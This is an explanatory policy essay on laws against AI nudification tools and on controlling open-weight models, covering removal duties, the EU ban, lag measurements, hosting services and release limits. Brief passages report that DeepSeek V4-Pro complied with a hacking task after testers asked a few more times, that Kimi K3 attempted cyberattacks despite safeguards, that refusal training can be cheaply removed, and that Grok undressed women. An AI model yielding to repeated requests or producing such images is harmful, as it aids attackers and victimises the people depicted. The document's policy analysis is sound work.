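The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The criminal part applied at once, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The study of the three forums ended in September 2025, so its results don't measure the effect of the removal duty.

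The duty could matter a lot on mainstream platforms. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images to X. X removed none within three weeks when the images were reported as nonconsensual, but quickly removed the same kind of content when it was reported as a copyright violation. X evidently could take the images down when it had a legal reason to. Critics fear that platforms will now delete lawful material as well, because checking a complaint takes longer than removing the material.

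The duty will probably have little effect elsewhere. One of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied seems to ignore removal requests and uses infrastructure in Belize. On the request board, posts disappear within days, usually before anyone could process a complaint, and by then others have saved the picture. The Act also does not cover the tools themselves. Two weeks after Congress passed it, Indicator found ten nudification services still using mainstream platforms to reach customers.

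Britain has gone further in punishing users. Sharing a fake intimate image has been a crime since 2024, and creating one, or asking someone else to, since February 2026. The government also said it would use the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to outlaw supplying the tools. In schools, police can often identify the culprit because the boy who made the picture tends to send it to his friends. In southern Spain, a juvenile court gave 15 pupils a year's probation in 2024 for fake nudes of their classmates, though the tool they used was still online. Whether such cases deter other pupils is unknown. The institute saw forum users argue that a nude photo that never existed can't be illegal.

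Rules aimed at foreign websites have had less success in Britain. Since July 2025, sites that show pornography there have had to verify that visitors are adults. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 163 of the 181 nudification sites were open to British visitors on 1 April 2026. Only two of those checked ages properly, while 61 asked visitors to click "yes" and 100 had no age check.

### The European ban

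The European Union has banned the tools themselves since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers agreed on the ban in May, after the outrage over Grok (Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026)), and added it to the AI Act's short list of prohibited practices. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it covers AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. It also applies to anyone who deploys a system to make such images.

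The maximum fine, €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, is the same as for face scraping. An anonymous operator with a company in Belize can probably ignore it. The rule on reasonable safety measures should have more effect, because it applies to companies that offer general image tools and have offices and revenue in Europe. A firm in xAI's position in December 2025 would now risk a large fine from the first day. Regulators and courts still have to decide what counts as reasonable, and how the rule applies to a developer whose published model other people have adapted.

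It is also unclear how far the ban applies to individual users. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager using an app at home may instead fall under national criminal law.

On the first day the Commission also sent formal requests for information, under the Digital Services Act, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. They must explain how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they have done about it. Search may be the most important of the four, since search engines sent the ten busiest sites 40 million visits in three months. A search company can also demote a site without finding its owner, and do so again when it returns under a new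 name.

The European ban is three days old and has no results to measure yet, and the American removal duty has existed for only half a year. Traffic firms already estimate each site's visitors by country, so researchers could judge the European ban by comparing visits from EU countries with visits from Britain or the United States over the coming year, much as economists did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. They would have to track new sites as well as current ones, and allow for Europeans who use a VPN.

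## Open-weight models: what can still be controlled

Europe's ban on nudification tools lets regulators act against companies, but the image models behind those tools are also on many private computers, where regulators can't see them. Language models that write software, and increasingly break into it, have spread the same way. Chinese developers publish the strongest of these models, and American companies build products on them. In the summer of 2026, the US government considered restricting them but decided against it for the time being.

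### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces, on its own servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a safeguard that users have bypassed, or withdraw the model. xAI used this control to cut Grok's undressing of women within two weeks in January 2026. If people had been running Grok on their own machines, xAI could have changed only its own copy.

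Publishing a model's weights ends these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The remaining safeguards are trained into the model, mainly as a tendency to decline harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can train that tendency away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Often this retraining isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, it complied after the testers asked a few more times. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also attempted cyberattacks despite its safeguards, according to the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber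 Capabilities* (2026).

Many legitimate users want a model that nobody can take back. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to anyone, and a business can build on one without worrying that the developer will change or discontinue it. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open model's score on an index of general ability, finds the first publicly available closed model that reached it, and counts the days since that closed model's release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model.

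The lag is longer for hacking ability. AISI compared models on short hacking exercises and on simulated company networks, and Barry made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Who measured | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
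| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. Developers may be training towards the public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Every figure in the table also starts from the day a closed model went on sale. The leading companies had those models earlier and have stronger ones they haven't released, so their security teams get a longer head start than the table suggests.

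Some dangerous capabilities have still spread quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is on the Entity List. The listing restricts what Americans may supply to Zhipu, so it does not cover downloading a file from the company.

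### American companies on Chinese models

The committees' chairmen investigated Airbnb, the food delivery platform DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

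Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models, and a sanction forbidding payments would not have stopped either company from using them. Running a model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will be sent to China, which was the main concern of the regulators who acted against DeepSeek's app.

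### Removing hacking skills before release

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit its hacking ability by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

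The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as K3, presumably because exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. How much the cuts protected anyone also depends on the alternatives. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scores 85.7 percent, so an attacker can use that model instead. Without the cuts, the best open score would have been 90.5 percent, so they lowered it by about 5 points, about half the drop in Moonshot's own model.

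Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model more thoroughly by starting earlier in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from all their models' training data. The models did not acquire the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of later training on such text, far longer than earlier safeguards had lasted, although they could still use the information if a user included it in the request. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the existing K3 with further training, so Moonshot's cuts to the training data presumably affected only that later stage.

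### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI, a London company, paid for much of the computing used to develop Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. In October 2022 it was delaying the release of version 1.5 while it worked on preventing illegal uses, but Runway, a New York company that had helped develop the model, published it anyway. Stability asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take the file down, then dropped the request.

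In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, the collection of image links that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. He recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. At the end of August 2024 Runway deleted version 1.5 from Hugging Face without explanation.

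When Runway removed the model, Hugging Face was recording millions of downloads of it a month, though many came from programs that fetch the file automatically. Programs that looked for it at Runway's address stopped working. Another Hugging Face account soon offered the same model, noting that it had no connection to Runway, and users could repair a broken program by changing one line. Copies on home computers were unaffected. Nobody seems to have measured whether use fell, but the removal delayed someone who wanted the model by perhaps ten minutes.

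Hugging Face could have deleted the replacement too, so it had more control over the outcome than Runway did. The most effective action by a sharing site so far has been Civitai's ban on files imitating real people, which removed a searchable catalogue but left thousands of its files in circulation elsewhere. Sites can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but changing one of the model's billions of numbers gives the file a new fingerprint while the model behaves the same. Some developers don't use sharing sites. For example, the French company Mistral released one of its best-known models in December 2023 by posting a link for BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another.

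### Hosted services and large computing facilities

Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a memory stick and runs on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Someone with an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second could download them in a day and a half. Running the model is harder because the weights should sit in graphics card memory, which would take almost 50 of the best consumer cards.

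Most people who use the largest open models therefore rent them from a hosting service, which runs the model and charges by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. Fireworks, one such service, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. Much like the developer of a closed model, a host has its customers' payment details, can filter requests, and is subject to court orders. Hosts are probably the best remaining point of control for the largest models.

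But hosts operate in many countries, and a customer turned away by one can try another. Many hosts also promise business customers not to keep their text, which leaves nothing to examine after an attack. Attackers also don't buy enough computing to stand out. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Models of a given ability keep getting smaller, so the advantage hosts have with Kimi K3 may last only a year or two for each level of capability.

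Large computing facilities matter much more for making new models than for running old ones. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies make or own them. This is one reason the United States restricts exports of the best chips to China. Chinese developers have still come within months of the leaders, though they might be closer without the restrictions. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of using banned Nvidia chips.

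In the same month, senior American officials discussed sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The officials dropped the idea for the time being after technology companies objected. The cloud ban would have affected some models much more than others. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model without dealing with Zhipu, so a cloud company could have kept hosting it. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting services to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which a ban could have forbidden.

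### Licences, purchasing rules and liability

Moonshot can plausibly enforce that clause because it knows who the large hosts are. Licence terms against misuse have a much worse record. Stable Diffusion's licence forbade using the model to harm minors or harass people, but the model became a standard base for fake nudes. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, though Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little more.

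Purchasing rules bind organisations that keep records and have something to lose. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. However, a contractor may not know which model it is running, because a supplier can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. With better records, a purchasing rule could protect the government's own systems from hidden flaws in these models, but it would not stop criminals from using the same models to attack those systems.

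Liability also falls mainly on visible companies. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument that the airline was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. A company that uses a free Chinese model to answer customers would struggle to blame the developer, which gives it a reason to test the model first. Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies that modify a general-purpose model take on some of a developer's legal obligations if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original, but hardly any customisation comes close to that.

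None of this deters someone who is already committing a crime. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committees. Liability gives the banks a stronger reason to secure their systems, but it doesn't deter an attacker who was already risking prison.

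### Building defences before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should stop hoping to limit dangerous capabilities to a few actors. Reproducing a leading model's capabilities gets cheaper every year, so preventing their spread would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and their users. She proposed preparing for a capability during what she called an adaptation buffer, the time between its first appearance and its wide availability.

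*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how society can prepare to avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. Against AI-assisted hacking, for example, a government could use laws to make some misuse harder, help power companies find and fix security flaws, and make sure they can restore service after an attack. It could take these steps without knowing who has the model.

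In hacking, open-weight models currently trail the best closed models by about half a year. In that time, a browser maker with its own engineers can scan its code with the best closed model and fix what it finds. Users are slower to install fixes, and criminals were still using the Coruna exploits on outdated iPhones nearly two years after Apple's fix.

Security fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described an experiment with the browser Firefox, whose developers publish each security fix in the public code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Shipping updates within hours would give attackers less time, so adaptation seems the right response here too, but it has to be much faster than software companies are used to.

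### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. Better chips and training methods let more people afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect) and give everyone who was already training models a better one for the same money (the performance effect). If the cost of a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years, within reach of many more companies. A leader still spending $100 million would then get eight times as much effective computing as it does today, and would discover the next dangerous capability first.

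This gives some support to the adaptation argument, because the leaders could warn others and build defences with stronger models than attackers have. But falling costs do little to explain why the present lag is so short, since at the rate in the example the cost of a model falls by only about a quarter in five months. Open models catch up in that time because a few companies spend heavily on training and then publish the models. American officials say that Chinese companies also train on the outputs of American models, which saves them part of the cost. Publication spares everyone else the cost of training, so the access effect takes only a day.

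Having a better model than the attacker protects against only some kinds of harm. Defenders can use it to find software flaws before attackers find them with weaker models, but it can't do much for a schoolgirl whose classmate uses an adequate image model to make fake images of her from a photo.

### Judging a model against the tools people already have

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that much of the alarm about open models ignores what people can already do without them. A model adds little danger by explaining something a search engine would also find. The paper proposes measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond that from existing tools, after accounting for existing defences and how easily society could strengthen them. It reviews studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds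 that most did not make this comparison. The evidence of added harm was much stronger for fake sexual images.

Judging a new model by the risk it adds to existing open models is hard to fault for any single release. This standard favours publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which does worse on Moonshot's hacking test than an existing open model. But the baseline rises as better open models are published. The best open score on that test would have been far lower a few months earlier, and K3, published in July 2026, solved only a third of the tasks. If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival's, no single release may ever look dangerous, yet open models could go from solving a third of such tasks to nearly all of them within a year. Also comparing each release with the open models available on a fixed date would show the accumulated change.

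The baseline also depends on whether closed models count as existing tools. Some with similar hacking ability were on sale months before GLM-5.2, and a criminal could have tried to use one. But their developers can detect an attack and close the account, so the open model adds risk mostly because nobody monitors its use.

### The case for limits before release

If nobody can recall a model, the developer's last chance to prevent its misuse comes before publication. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers access or releasing a model in stages. Staged release lets a developer stop if something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw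 or recall a general-purpose model, but once the weights are published, this could remove only the official copy.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He opposes a ban on open models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and so would ignore it (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In a statement for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also wants tighter controls on chips and on training models on other companies' outputs.

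Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter that summer urging the US government not to restrict open models. The letter (Microsoft, 2026) argues that models anyone can download, inspect and modify spread the benefits of AI and give Americans more control over the technology. Supporters also say open models help defenders, who can run them on sensitive systems without sending data outside. Amodei doubts that defenders gain more than attackers. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and Anthropic competes with free ones.

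Neither side of the debate has much evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models, and the answer probably differs between organisations. A bank with a security team can use an open model to find its own security flaws, but a dentist's practice has nobody to do this and is now worth an attacker's effort.

Limits before release work only if every developer near the frontier accepts them. American rules would not bind Moonshot, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models excludes open ones, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports. Chinese companies have set some limits themselves. Moonshot made its cuts, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. That delay is long enough to warn a few software makers.

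Beijing could impose further limits. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The officials wanted to protect Chinese technology, but restrictions would also limit foreign attackers' access, though the effect might be small. On Raschka's figures, the best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so an end to Chinese releases would lengthen the lag by roughly that much if American companies kept publishing at their present pace.

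### Where the comparison with spyware and face search breaks down

A published model lacks the continuing needs that make spyware vendors and face search firms vulnerable to pressure, so the same measures can affect only the next model. Sanctions on Moonshot might delay Kimi K4 but would not affect existing copies of K3.1 Pro. Developers need chips, engineers and money to make new models, and governments can see these more easily than a spyware vendor's rented servers.

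An old model can still become less useful to attackers. Someone who uses a 2026 model to look for software flaws in 2030 will be searching programs that their developers have presumably checked with much better models. This protects people only if they install the updates that fix the flaws. People have no comparable protection from fake nudes, because an old image model works just as well on a new photo.

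Some harms also require physical materials. A person who used a model to help make a dangerous virus would still need laboratory equipment and genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, but not all of them do. Requiring these checks would create a control that works no matter which model the customer used, if any.

A measure that stops nearly a third of users can substantially reduce harms that are small and numerous. If 30 percent fewer pupils make fake nudes, roughly 30 percent fewer girls appear in them. A single catastrophe is different, because one success among many attempts is enough. Suppose 10 people would each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster with a freely available model. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent, and deterring three of them lowers it almost proportionally, to about 7 percent. With 1,000 such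 people, a disaster is almost certain even if 300 are deterred.

The people who give up are also likely to be the least dangerous, judging by darknet markets, where the median trader who left after a market closed had done a tenth as much business as the median trader who stayed. Friction would therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of users. It could help more by delaying misuse, if somebody used the delay to vaccinate people or repair the power grid's software.
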